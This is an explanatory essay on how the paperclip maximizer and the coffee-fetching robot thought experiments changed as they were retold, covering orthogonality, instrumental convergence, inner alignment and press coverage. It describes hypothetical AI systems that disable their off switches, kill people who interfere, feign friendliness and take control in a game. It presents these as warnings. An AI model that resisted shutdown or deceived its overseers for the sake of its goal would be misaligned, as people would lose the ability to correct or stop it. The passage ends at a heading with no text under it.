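# How the paperclip maximizer and the coffee-fetching robot became stories of evil or stupid machines

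## What the two examples are meant to show

The paperclip maximizer and the coffee-fetching robot are two thought experiments from AI safety, the study of how to keep capable artificial intelligence from doing harm. Each describes a machine that endangers people even though nobody built it to hurt anyone and it has not malfunctioned. The paperclip example dates from 2003 and the coffee robot from the mid-2010s. Writers have retold both many times, often changing what goes wrong and why.

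In the paperclip story, a superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than people at planning and invention, has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more of them. In time it turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories, and humanity dies because the machine has used up what people need to live. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly Paperclip Maximizer)*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, even competent designers without malice could end up with such a machine.

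Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the coffee story in *Scientific American*'s *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot is told only to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, puts it in one line: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

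### Final goals and instrumental goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the example of tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will*. Many people file one every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they care about.

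The coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise. Most people value their own survival for itself. Bostrom points out that designers could build a machine that doesn't, and that in many situations it would still have reason to keep itself running because its goal lies in the future. Retellings usually miss his further point that software can copy itself, so what matters to a software agent may be that something with the same goal carries on, even in a different machine. A coffee robot would have little reason to prevent its own shutdown if a reliable copy were already in the queue at the café.

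A system could still have survival as a final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) restates the usual worry that self-preservation is a means to many ends, then describes another mechanism. Suppose people want a system to shut down, but it treats steps toward a goal as the goal itself. It gets a little credit for each step toward shutdown, so it has an incentive to stay on and collect more. In this case survival has become an end in itself, which the coffee example doesn't require.

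Researchers usually write a system's goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as it can. When outcomes are uncertain, the system multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results to get an action's expected utility. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C.

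Suppose the coffee robot's utility function assigns 1 to "coffee delivered" and 0 to everything else, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9 and disabling it has an expected utility of 1. The function assigns no separate value to the robot's existence or to the person who wanted to press the switch, and the second omission matters as much as the first. If tampering with the switch carried a penalty of 0.2, disabling it would have an expected utility of only 0.8, and the robot would leave it alone. So the argument applies to machines whose goal leaves out most of what people care about, not to every machine that has a goal.

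### Orthogonality, and a civilization paid in paperclips

The paperclip story describes a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips. Many listeners find this implausible because they think anything that clever would notice how pointless paperclips are.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, with possible minds at more or less any point. He allows some exceptions, since a system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

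Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way except when it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill. Defining intelligence to include good sense about ends can make the thesis false, but the new definition doesn't change what the machine can do.

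Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the most accessible argument for the thesis in 2018 on a podcast hosted by the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. MIRI published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. In Yudkowsky's example, a being from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. Humanity would get very good at making paperclips, and the offer would not make anyone stupid. Farmers would keep harvesting food, since a starving civilization makes no paperclips. Scientists would look for better ways to make them. If aliens started a war, people would defend themselves so they could keep making paperclips.

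Like the paid civilization, a machine that pursues paperclips for their own sake has to work out how many paperclips each plan will produce and which plan will produce the most. These are questions of fact, and Yudkowsky claims that the machine can answer them just as well as the civilization can.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry written by Yudkowsky and edited by him and others, separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that at least one possible agent design maximizes paperclips. The strong claim is that such an agent needs no twist or blind spot to keep pursuing that goal, so it can be as capable as the goal allows. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, which no one could do however much they were paid.

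The illustration shows convincingly that skill at making paperclips doesn't depend on paperclips being worth making. It is less convincing against the objection that the paid civilization has a sensible reason to make them, the wealth, and that a machine with no further reason would think it over and stop. Yudkowsky answers this with a second argument, about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and is against them now. A paperclip machine that considers taking up a nicer goal will likewise judge the change by its present goal and count it as a loss.

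This seems right for a machine with one clear and settled goal. People are not like that, and Yudkowsky conceded to Harris that making a human smarter may well change the human's values. We can't tell from a thought experiment whether a real AI system would be more like the settled machine or more like a person. The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. Yudkowsky draws a hopeful conclusion from it as well as a grim one, because if almost any goal is possible, a kind goal is possible too.

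### Instrumental convergence

A strange goal that seems harmless in itself can become dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and getting more resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach would count better with more computers, and would have reason to stop people from unplugging them.

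Yudkowsky explained the idea to Harris using the example of an enormous alien machine. Visitors who found superconductors inside it could guess, without knowing what it was for, that some intelligence had designed it, because many different purposes require using energy efficiently. Deception can also serve many purposes, so a paperclip machine might pretend to be friendly without wanting to deceive for its own sake, much as a conman may lie only to get the money.

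A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit an agent's use of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification, and then to check again, for as long as no other action scores higher. But he also qualifies his thesis in ways that short retellings leave out. An agent may use up more resources than it gains by trying to acquire them if it lacks efficient technology or has rivals of similar power. He claims only that "many" intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue these things.

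The coffee robot depends on instrumental convergence alone, since there is nothing strange about wanting coffee fetched. The paperclip maximizer needs orthogonality as well.

### Where the goal comes from

Whether the two theses are true does not depend on how the machine got its goal. But retellings nearly always include an explanation of how it did, and that explanation changes the lesson.

A specified goal is one that designers state and try to put into the system. The coffee robot has one. Russell's wider warning in *If We Succeed* is also about specified goals. He expects trouble from objectives "that we ourselves have inserted", which doesn't require a machine to become conscious and invent its own. A learned goal is one that a system ends up with through training, and it may differ from what the designers wanted. In machine learning, engineers choose a measure of success and an algorithm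 adjusts the system until it scores well. Nobody writes down the resulting goal, and the system may not have a goal at all.

A mismatch can therefore occur in two places. Outer alignment means that the stated training objective matches what people want. Inner alignment means that the goal the system learns matches that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced both terms, as the Substack explainer *Inner alignment problem* notes.

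Their toy case is a program that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so training rewards "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the program may navigate skillfully to the red objects rather than to a door. The engineers rewarded the right thing, so outer alignment has succeeded, but inner alignment has failed. Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, though only as an analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but some humans decide not to have children.

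"Risks from Learned Optimization" strictly applies "inner alignment" to learned systems that themselves search among possible plans for those that score well, and it describes its own analysis as speculative. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger put the distinction more simply, as the difference between the function engineers train a model on and the objective the model learns to follow. This simpler version is precise enough for judging a retelling.

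Nobody could have called the paperclip maximizer a failure of inner alignment in 2003, because the phrase dates from 2019. A writer could still have had in mind a goal that no one chose, and Yudkowsky has complained since 2018 that the retellings lost this idea.

### Malice, stupidity and four questions

In the malice reading, the machine harms people out of hatred, a lust for power or a built-in survival instinct. Its symbol is the killer robot from the *Terminator* films. Yudkowsky told Harris that journalists insist on putting the robot's picture on every article about the subject. Russell called Hollywood's spontaneously evil machines "just silly".

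Hatred is easy to spot in a retelling, but a survival instinct is harder to spot because the coffee robot really does protect itself. A few words are enough to change the reason from "it can't finish the errand if somebody switches it off" to "it wants to live". The difference matters in practice because engineers could simply leave self-preservation out if it were an instinct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that some people have argued that a machine will not resist the off switch unless someone programs it to. They answer that the incentive comes from having an objective at all.

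The stupidity reading comes in two forms. In one, the machine covers the world in paperclips because it can't grasp what its owner obviously meant. LessWrong says the behaviour may look like "super-stupidity", and by human standards it would be. But a machine that can fool people into thinking it is friendly must understand them rather well. This form of the reading confuses knowing what people want with having the goal of providing it.

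In the other form, the makers are fools. The story easily takes this form when someone tells an AI to make paperclips, usually in a paperclip factory. Yudkowsky compared such stories to film plots, which need somebody to be stupid so that there is a conflict. This form can be hard to separate from Russell's argument, because he also traces the harm to what people put into the machine. But he is thinking of able people attempting the very hard task of stating human preferences completely and correctly. A story about a badly stated goal becomes a story about fools only when a little common sense would have prevented the disaster.

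Four questions help to place any given retelling.

1. **Who chose the goal?** It may be a designer, a factory owner or nobody. A goal that nobody chose takes the foolish order out of the story, though people may still have been careless in how they trained the machine.
2. **Does the machine understand what people want?** If it doesn't, a cleverer machine would be a safer one. If it understands and has some other goal, more intelligence makes matters worse.
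3. **What motive does the teller give it?** Lying, resisting shutdown and even killing are compatible with both original examples. What counts is whether the machine does these things for their own sake or for the sake of paperclips or coffee.
4. **What causes the harm?** In the originals it is the capable pursuit of a goal that leaves people out. A retelling may blame hatred, a misunderstanding or a reckless order instead, and each of these suggests its own easy remedy: build no hatred in, make the machine cleverer, hire more sensible staff.

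## The paperclip example from 2003 to 2017: from arbitrary goal to factory order

The earliest known paperclip text is a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In a thread titled "who cares if humanity is doomed", he wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have any of the qualities under discussion besides intelligence. He instead expected "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems "stupid" to people only because they judge it with the whole of their human morality.

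The example contained an answer to the stupidity reading from the start. People who call a planet covered in paperclips a waste are judging what is worth having, and the machine may still have planned flawlessly.

The word "hostile" is more awkward, because it suggests malice. In the same thread, Yudkowsky gave AIXI-tl as an example of what he meant. AIXI-tl is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward, within fixed limits on computing time and program length. Yudkowsky described it as "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". A nonsentient machine can't hate anyone, so "hostile" has to refer to what it would do to people. A reader who saw the word without the example could easily have thought he meant malice.

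Yudkowsky did not explain how the machine got its goal. Since 2018 he has said that he was thinking of a goal nobody chose. The 2003 sentence is equally compatible with that and with a programmer typing the goal in.

### Bostrom's paperclip machines

Later the same year, Bostrom (2003) used the example twice in six pages in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It first appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other inventions, where he describes two machines to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. One has the goal of serving humanity, or a particular person, and has no desire to revolt. The other has a goal that is "something completely arbitrary", for which his example is making as many paperclips as it can, and it would fight any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom needed both machines because his point was that a superintelligence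 could have either goal.

Bostrom returns to the paperclips when he discusses how the makers of the first superintelligence might fail to give it the "philanthropic" goal he wanted it to have. They might decide to build it to serve only a select group. Or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system and end up with a machine whose top goal is making paperclips.

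Nobody in this passage asks for paperclips. The programmers mean well but end up with a machine that has the paperclip goal by mistake. Bostrom leaves open whether they specified the wrong goal or specified a good one that the machine failed to adopt. The first reading, which would make this a failure of outer alignment, is probably the natural one for 2003, since the mistake lies in the design of the goal system and Bostrom assumed at the time that designers would specify a machine's motivations.

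Bostrom next describes a "false utopia", a future that people might think desirable now but that would turn out to have lost something essential. He then warns, "We need to be careful about what we wish for". The warning fits the false utopia well but the paperclips badly, because nobody had wished for them. A quick reader could apply it to both and take the paperclip example as a story about a careless wish, which is much easier to remember than one about an unspecified error in a goal system.

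Bostrom's machine is also intelligent enough to understand people. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, so that clumsy wording would do less damage. It could estimate how people would have judged an outcome if they had thought about it carefully for a very long time. This helps only if the machine has the goal of acting on what it learns, which is why Bostrom thought the choice of its top goal was so important.

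Bostrom also gave an early version of the argument that a machine will keep its goal. A friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you, he wrote, is not your friend. He restricted the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal and said that humans might not have one. He recommended building superintelligence with such a goal because a friendly machine would stay friendly, but the same design would keep a paperclip machine making paperclips.

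In the paper, Bostrom concluded that the safest course was probably to develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons built with nanotechnology. Years later, a feature in the NZ Herald still quoted his view that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed it.

### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky's message predates the first public appearance of Bostrom's paper by more than four months. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and by 5 August it was on his website. But authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so he may have written the paperclip passages before March.

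By then the two men had known each other's ideas for years. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Posthuman mind control* (1999), commended Bostrom for imagining AIs that were "reasonably alien", although he thought their minds should work even less like human ones. He also claimed there that he could write an AI with no initial goals at all, unlike the paperclip maximizer, which starts with one. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Yudkowsky twice, once on whether a confined AI could talk its way out and once on friendly AI, but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

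Later writers disagree about who invented the example. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older entry from the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, names Bostrom as the first to describe it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited Yudkowsky in 2012. Yudkowsky remembers writing an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without result. The dates are not enough to settle who invented the example, and the two may well have thought of it separately. But it is clear from them that the example had no single official meaning by the end of 2003, which matters for any later complaint that people got it wrong.

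By February 2004 the paperclip example had also appeared on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. (One chronology dates the first discussion there to June of that year, four months too late.) In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), a message of 15 February, Yudkowsky argued with another member, Keith Henson, about whether copies of an AI could stay in agreement when millions of light years apart. He had already used paperclips as an example of a goal that stays constant while the machine learns better ways to reach it.

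Henson doubted that the goal would stay constant. He suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might try plastic instead of metal, or move on to report covers, which do the job better. Eventually it might give up on fastening papers and produce magnetic media instead.

Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as an instrumental goal, as office workers do. They want paperclips to keep their papers together, and will switch to something better if they find it. A machine with paperclips as its final goal could know this and have no reason to act on it.

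Yudkowsky added that if you want anything besides paperclips, "you should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". This passing remark is weak evidence, but eleven months after his first message, he was describing a paperclip machine as something a person might choose to build.

### "The AI does not hate you"

The best-known reply to the view that the AI is malicious did not originally mention paperclips. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The editors of the old wiki put this line at the top of their paperclip article, and Yudkowsky also used it in his own undated reference entry, *Paperclip maximizer*.

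In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered a list of claims that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. One was that a paperclip maximizer "doesn't hate you" but could use your atoms for paperclips, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. An opportunity cost is what you give up by not putting something to its best alternative use, which here means the paperclips the machine could have made from your atoms. In reply to the claim about orthogonality, Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the rest of that claim too full of jargon to judge.

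An adult body contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four ordinary paperclips, so a machine would lose very little by sparing someone. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it still has a reason to use that iron, because its goal gives no weight to anything else. But four paperclips per person would be a poor reason to start a fight with people who could fight back.

Bostrom gave a better reason in August 2014, in remarks quoted by Kathleen Miles in the *Huffington Post*. He said the AI would quickly realize that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and only then mentioned the atoms in human bodies. A machine that is switched off may never make another paperclip, so preventing that is a far stronger motive than getting iron from people. The coffee robot has the same motive, and a careless retelling can turn it into a will to live in both stories.

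Aaronson addressed the malice reading in May 2012, when a correspondent asked him whether an AI with no capacity for empathy would become a psychopath. He answered on his blog that the question made the machine too human, because "psychopath" suggests a deviation from a human norm, and human norms never applied to the paperclip maximizer. He compared it to a nuclear weapon, which is terrible but nobody would call a psychopath. He still thought such a machine would destroy the entire Earth to get more iron.

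The word "psychopath" partly fits the machine. A psychopath may hurt people without hating them, because their suffering matters little to him, and the same is true of the machine. But he also has human appetites for status, excitement or control over others, which the machine lacks. A writer who calls the machine a psychopath implies that it has them, even if he doesn't mean to.

Conversely, one of Aaronson's readers suggested in the comments that Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, could itself be a kind of paperclip maximizer, with security in place of paperclips. It treats people as a hazard because it cannot rely on them to be loyal. On this view, Skynet does everything it does in the films without hating anyone. Whether a telling is a malice reading depends on the reason the teller gives for the killing and has little to do with how much killing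 there is.

### "Super-stupidity" and a mathematician's doubt

The old wiki also answered the charge of "super-stupidity". It explained that covering the Earth with paperclip factories would be stupid for a human because it would sacrifice life, love and variety, which humans value for their own sake, but that the machine has no such goals. It concluded that an AI which nobody had specifically made benevolent would be "almost as dangerous as if it were designed to be malevolent".

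LessWrong Wiki's version starts more modestly than most, with a paperclip maximizer of roughly human abilities that might simply collect paperclips, or earn money and buy them. It would then start improving its own intelligence, and each improvement would make the next one easier. LessWrong Wiki also allows for a disaster without this runaway growth. In a society that had already handed most of its work to machines, an AI of no great general intelligence might take over using some fairly narrow trick.

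Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, objected in a comment on Aaronson's post that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't actually exist. He asked what would stop such an intelligent being from thinking, "Hang on, why do I care so much about paperclips?" He distinguished this from the weaker objection that the idea is outlandish, which he admitted could be answered by pointing out that such a maximizer is at least logically possible.

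Aaronson thought this was the central issue. He asked Gowers to imagine that the machine feels the robot equivalent of an orgasm whenever it makes a paperclip. A few intelligent people, he said, decide that sex isn't worth the trouble when they could be doing mathematics, but most don't, however intelligent they are. He added that the machine might have as little ethical concern for humans as humans have for bacteria or fleas, and that if it ever felt remorse, it would be for stealing iron from another paperclip maximizer.

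Gowers replied that this made the machine rather easy to compare with a human, although Aaronson had set out to show that such comparisons fail. Aaronson agreed that such a machine would be no harder to understand than "a human with an extremely unusual fetish". He called the general difficulty a paradox of imaginability. Science fiction writers who want to portray an utterly alien mind have to give it motives that readers can follow, which means it is no longer utterly alien.

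This partly explains what happened to the paperclip story. "It maximizes paperclips" describes what the machine does, and listeners want to know why it does it. People who retell the story therefore feel some pressure to supply a reason, such as a craving, an obsession, or an order from the boss. Each reason makes the machine easier to picture and changes the argument a little.

Yudkowsky's reference entry avoids the problem by giving no psychology at all. It defines the machine by a rule of choice. Suppose that *n* paperclips come into existence over the lifetime of the universe and that *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on stand for the number of seconds each one lasts. The utility function is then

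*U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

so ten paperclips that last one day each are worth the same as one that lasts ten days. The machine estimates the expected value of *U* for the actions it considers and takes the one with the highest. It doesn't have to be a perfect calculator. All that Yudkowsky requires is that when it has evaluated two actions, it always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips.

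This definition doesn't mention pleasure, a factory or an owner. A machine of this kind could consider Gowers's question and might even answer it correctly, for instance by concluding that its programmers had made an error. That answer would lead it to give up paperclips only if doing so somehow produced more of them.

That seems to answer the strong objection, as long as the machine has this design. The weak objection holds up better than Gowers's own concession suggests. Logical possibility is enough to establish the orthogonality thesis, but a warning about real machines needs some reason to expect that one would be built around a single fixed rule, and the definition gives no such reason.

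### The factory moves to the beginning

In the 2003 version, factories appear at the end of the story, when the machine turns the Earth into them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) instead begins with a factory. It describes "An AI, designed to manage production in a factory", whose final goal is to maximize the manufacture of paperclips and which converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The wording appears in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 8* (2020), a summary of the chapter on a book blog.

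The AI runs a factory, so its goal presumably came from the factory's owners, who presumably wanted paperclips, though Bostrom does not say who set it. In the 2003 version, well-meaning programmers had given the AI its paperclip goal by mistake. Here the goal is intended, and the surprise is how far the machine takes it.

The place of the sentence in the book matters. It belongs to a chapter on what Bostrom calls malignant failures, in which the makers of a very powerful AI get its goal wrong and the result is catastrophic. The philosopher John Danaher summarized the chapter in August 2014 for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In a "perverse instantiation" the machine achieves the stated goal in a way its makers never intended. Told to make people smile, it paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. In "infrastructure profusion" it pours nearly everything within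 reach into the means of achieving its goal, and people lose what they need. ("Mind crime", the remaining category, concerns harm to simulated minds inside the machine.)

Bostrom used the paperclip factory to illustrate infrastructure profusion, in which a machine causes harm because nothing limits what it will use up in pursuit of its goal. The goal calls for more paperclips and the owners get them, so the machine hasn't misunderstood anything.

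Asking for fewer paperclips wouldn't help much either, as Bostrom's 2012 example of the 32 paperclips shows. *Superintelligence 12: Malignant failure modes*, a discussion guide from an online reading group, makes the same point with ten. This is the part of the factory story that listeners most need and seldom hear. Without it, ordering a sensible number looks like the obvious remedy.

Even sympathetic readers came to explain the AI's behavior as a misunderstanding. The book blog took the smiling faces example to show how a superintelligence "may misinterpret the intentions of the programmers". Bostrom argues in the chapter that the AI may fully understand that its makers meant something else, but that its final goal is the one they wrote into it, which doesn't include doing what they meant.

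He did make the programmers look less foolish than before. In 2003 they had made "a big mistake", but in Danaher's account of the book "even a minor error" is enough, such as failing to foresee every implication of the system they have programmed. That requires much more than common sense, and no team could be sure of doing it, so readers may feel some sympathy for the programmers. Unfortunately, the factory example makes that sympathy less likely, because readers who picture a manager telling an all-powerful machine to make as many paperclips as possible will probably think the manager is foolish.

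Adding the factory also removed the original reason for choosing paperclips. The old wiki's editors had explained that the goal was a good illustration because nobody was likely to implement it and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, it carried no emotional weight. They wanted an arbitrary goal so that listeners would see that an intelligent machine need not share human values. But a paperclip manufacturer has a reason to implement the goal, so it is no longer arbitrary, and listeners learn instead about the danger of taking a sensible business aim too far. That danger is also real, but it has more to do with instrumental convergence than with orthogonality.

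The book shows that the factory came from Bostrom, one of the two people who first used the example, and not from journalists. An interview passage in Vice's profile of him, apparently in his own words, is even clearer. In it, people create a superintelligence and ask it for as many paperclips as possible, and he adds, "Maybe we built it to run our paper-clip factory." The "maybe" suggests that he regarded the factory as optional. The version that Miles quoted that August had no factory and no order, only an AI "whose only goal" was paperclips. Bostrom seems to have told the story whichever way suited the occasion, and he was still using the factory in 2018.

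### How the press told it

Journalists made changes of their own. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Angela Chen (2014) introduced Bostrom to readers of the *Chronicle of Higher Education* by saying that the end of the world might come not from "an evil robot overlord" but from a superintelligence that just wants more paperclips. She credited Bostrom with inventing the example to expose mistakes in how people think about such machines, and reported his view that the danger need not come from evil motives.

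Chen took care to keep malice out of the story, but she made the machine seem stupid by blaming a lack of common sense and "bad programming" instead. This is half right. The machine does lack something that any sane person has, and it is natural to call that common sense. But common sense usually means knowing things, such as that nobody wants a billion paperclips. A machine that lacked such knowledge would get better with more intelligence, while Bostrom's machine gets worse.

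The Vice profile drew the lesson that people need to be careful about how they tell computers to do things, which generalizes the factory version. It also added "vast arrays of human batteries" powering the robots that make the paperclips. The batteries seem to come from the film *The Matrix*, in which machines farm people for energy. The machine in Bostrom's story has a use for people's atoms and a reason to stop them from interfering, but it would have no need to keep anyone captive.

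*The Economist* published the most revealing of these accounts in 2016 under the headline "Frankenstein's paperclips". The website Innovation Toronto reposted it as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*. The article quotes Bostrom's 2003 paper and stays close to it in much of the text, so readers can see exactly where the two differ.

Bostrom had written of a superintelligence "whose sole goal" is to make paperclips. *The Economist* asked readers to imagine an AI "which decides to amass as many paperclips as possible". The change may only have been meant to make the sentence livelier. But a machine that decides to amass paperclips must have had some earlier goal or whim that led it to do so, and this wording hides the designers' mistake. It also hints at rebellion, since the machine has picked its own purpose. Russell warned against this idea when he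 traced the danger to objectives that people give machines.

A later passage of *The Economist*'s text, which Innovation Toronto also posted as *Frankenstein's paperclips*, joins two points that Bostrom had kept apart. In 2003 he put the paperclips under the heading of motives. Under a separate heading, on how artificial minds might work, he wrote that they could avoid some human errors and still make others "that not even the most hapless human would make", but he gave no example. *The Economist* used the paperclips as the example, writing that AIs might avoid some human errors while making other kinds of mistake, "such as fixating on paperclips". Bostrom's paperclip machine had made no mistake by its own standards. The new phrase turned its goal into an error, which somebody could in principle point out and a cleverer machine would notice unaided.

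The headline suggests malice instead. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature has human motives for revenge: he is lonely and his maker has rejected him. *The Economist* also linked the paperclips to an old tradition of "machines that turn on their creators", although a paperclip maximizer doesn't turn on anyone, because it was never loyal to anyone. A reader of the whole article could therefore have pictured a vengeful machine from the headline and a confused one from the text, even though the article also quoted Bostrom accurately.

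This handful of accounts can't show how often each change occurred in the press as a whole, but it does show that one word can be enough to change the story. Most readers, and probably the writer, would have passed over "decides".

### A game about paperclips

In October 2017 the designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which people play as the machine. It is a clicker game, in which the player presses a button to make a number go up and then buys improvements that make it go up faster. At first each press makes one paperclip, and the player sets the price, sells the paperclips and buys more wire. Much later in the game, the player converts all the matter in the universe into paperclips.

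The paperclip story had long been a joke as well as an argument. The LessWrong Wiki lists a forum account called Clippy that posted as a paperclip maximizer trying to talk to humans, a Facebook page that commented on the news from a similar point of view, and Lantz's clicker game. Unlike the forum jokes, which were for people who already knew the example, the game could reach anyone with a browser.

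The game opens as a factory version, with a business that makes paperclips for sale, but in most other respects it is more faithful to the original example than the press accounts are. The player's AI has to earn the trust of its human operators, partly by giving them things they want, such as a cure for cancer. Once it has enough trust, it releases hypnotic drones and takes control. The AI has to understand people to do this, but it doesn't have to hate them. People stop mattering in the game once they are no longer useful for making paperclips.

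The game also provides an answer to Aaronson's paradox. It gives no reason for the machine to care about paperclips, and players don't seem to need one. They want the number of paperclips to go up because the game counts them. For an hour or two, a person of normal intelligence and morals makes every decision for the sake of paperclips, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition and about as close as anyone can get to the maximizer's point of view. Players can't learn from the game how a machine might come to have such a goal without anyone wanting it to, because the goal is already set on the opening screen.

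### Eight tellings compared

The table applies the four questions to eight tellings. "Open" means the teller left the matter unsettled. Both 2003 texts allow for a goal that nobody wanted, but the later versions with a factory do not. The originators did not give the machine hatred or a survival instinct in any of these tellings.

| Telling | Who chose the goal? | Does the machine understand what people want? | What is its motive? | What causes the harm? |
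|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Extropians message, March 2003 | Open | Open | Paperclips; "hostile" only in its effects | Great intelligence without human morals |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Nobody wanted it; programmers made a mistake | It could | Paperclips | Capable pursuit of a goal that leaves people out |
| Aaronson, 2012 | Its programmers, by implication | Open | Paperclips; he rejects "psychopath" | The machine uses the Earth as raw material |
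| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | The factory's owners, by implication | It may, but has no goal of providing it | Paperclips | No limit on the resources it uses |
| Chen, 2014 | Its programmers | Doubtful; it lacks common sense | Paperclips, without evil intent | Bad programming |
| *The Economist*, 2016 | The AI, which "decides" | Open | A fixation, under a headline about Frankenstein | A mistake by the machine |
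| Yudkowsky's challenge to Caplan, 2016 | Open | Open | Paperclips, without hatred | People's atoms have another use |
| *Universal Paperclips*, 2017 | Already in place when play begins | Yes, well enough to win their trust | Paperclips | Efficient play |

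## The coffee-fetching robot from 2014 to 2017: self-preservation without a survival instinct

The coffee robot's forerunner was a chess robot that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). An earlier speaker had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might rather have heard about chess machines. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that even a chess robot could do harm. It can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so by its own standard any action that lets this happen is very bad. It will therefore try to stop people from unplugging it, and it will also copy itself to other machines and steal resources.

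This reasoning doesn't involve a survival instinct. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". But in ordinary English a drive is an urge an animal is born with. He also encouraged the comparison with living things by telling his audience that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Four years later Aaronson rejected almost the same comparison for the paperclip maximizer.

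Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described a deadlier robot. Roboticists, he wrote, often reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, and a utility function that counts only chess games gives no "negative weight to murder". So it "will become a killer out of the drive for self-protection". Someone who read only that last phrase would think the robot kills because it wants to live, rather than to play more chess.

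In April 2014 the publisher of the journal version promoted it with a press release, which Cision carried under the title *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* The release's writer compared the scenario to the plot of a *Terminator* film and warned that a chess computer "could be a very sore loser" if you beat it. Omohundro's robot feels no resentment and would protect itself whether it won or lost.

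Omohundro (2016) condensed the argument that January in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writing that if your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stop anybody from turning you off, because you can't play once you're off. His nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, he wrote, but people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object. Others had told him that the argument applied only to creatures that evolved, or only to emotional ones. He replied that it applied to anything that tries to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria, except in a few odd cases such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

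### From chess to coffee

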